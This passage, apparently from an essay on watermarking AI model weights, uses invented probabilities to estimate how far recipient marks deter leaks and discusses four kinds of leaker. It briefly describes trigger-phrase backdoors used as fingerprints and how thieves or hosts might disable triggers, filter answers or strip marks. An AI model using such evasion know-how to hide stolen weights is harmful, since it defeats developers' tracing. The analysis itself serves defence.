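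A leaker faces a penalty only if the leak surfaces, the owner works out whose copy it was, someone then identifies the person, and a court or employer acts. The overall chance is the product of the four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has succeeded:

*P*(penalty) = *P*(leak surfaces) × *P*(copy traced) × *P*(person identified) × *P*(penalty follows)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer lends a model to ten customers, and an employee of one of them is thinking of posting it online. The developer has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the leak, and then a 90 per cent chance of reading the recipient mark. The customer can identify the employee from its records half the time, and half of those identified are penalised. The employee's risk of being penalised is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18 per cent.

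Without recipient marks, the developer would have to find the right customer in some other way. If it had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the employee's risk would be 4 per cent. If the penalty were $300,000, as in the damages Caridi had to pay Warner Bros., the mark would raise the expected cost of leaking from $12,000 to $54,000. The next table changes one or two of the figures at a time.

| Situation | Chance of a penalty |
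|---|---|
| No recipient mark | 4% |
| Original example | 18% |
| Mark readable 99% of the time instead of 90% | 20% |
| Employee identified 90% of the time instead of 50% | 32% |
| Penalty follows 90% of the time instead of 50% | 32% |
| Both of the last two changes | 58% |

Adding a mark makes a large difference, but once the mark is fairly reliable, improving it further adds little. The developer then gains more from good access logs at the customer's end and a contract it is willing to enforce. Mistral's joke about attribution may have been good public relations, but it gave other customers' employees little reason to expect a penalty for a leak.

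The calculation also assumes that leakers weigh their risks. An "over-enthusiastic" employee may not, and someone who leaks a model on principle may accept the penalty.

### Four kinds of leaker

**A careless customer** does not mean to leak the model, but might leave it on a server that too many people can reach, as the talent agency did with its films. If the contract makes the customer liable for any leak of its copy, nobody has to identify the person responsible, so that factor can be left out of the calculation. With the other figures from the example and a 90 per cent chance of enforcing the contract, the chance that the customer is held liable after a leak is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Recipient marks should work best on this kind of customer, because it has a known address and money to lose, and can avoid most of the risk with ordinary security.

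**A departing employee** of the developer may take the weights to a competitor, which can run them on private servers. If that lowers the chance that the theft surfaces from 80 to 5 per cent, the 18 per cent risk in the example falls to about 1 per cent, however good the mark is. The employee may not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and no mark on a model can trace such leaks.

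**An anonymous intruder** who publishes the weights reveals the leak, but the mark identifies only the copy. A mark that records the time and server, like that of Brown and colleagues, may show which weakness to fix, but it still does not identify the intruder. If the intruder stole a customer's copy, the mark points to the customer, and a spiteful intruder might choose a copy to get that customer blamed.

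**A foreign state** can avoid both detection and punishment. Banerjee, in a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer could easily recognise its model if a state published it or sold access to it, for example by entering a secret phrase that the developer had trained the model to respond to. That holds if the state neither disables the trigger nor filters the answers. But a state that wants the model for its own military or research has no reason to publish it or sell access. Even if the theft is discovered, a court can seldom punish a government. The developer's own government might use a watermark match as evidence for sanctions, but it would still need to show who took the weights.

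### Announce the marks, keep the keys secret

A potential leaker responds to the risk they believe they face. In the example, an employee who does not know about the mark will act as if the risk were 4 per cent, when it is really 18. The mark may still identify the employee, but by then the model is public. This may have happened with Caridi, who had sent his screeners to Sprague for years without trouble before a new mark exposed him.

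The developer should therefore tell every recipient, before delivery, that each copy carries a different mark and what happens if it leaks. It should also disclose any trigger marks, because they are backdoors. The announcement may prompt a leaker to compare copies with other recipients or try to remove the mark, but this risk is small if the codewords can withstand collusion and removing the mark would damage the model.

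The developer has to keep the key secret, because anyone who has it can remove the mark. How much else the developer can reveal depends on the type of mark. Knowing the method does not help a thief find a faint pattern, but it often lets a host suppress planted answers.

A developer could also falsely claim that its models are marked. This takes no technical work and might deter leaks for a while, but the first leak the developer failed to trace would expose the bluff.
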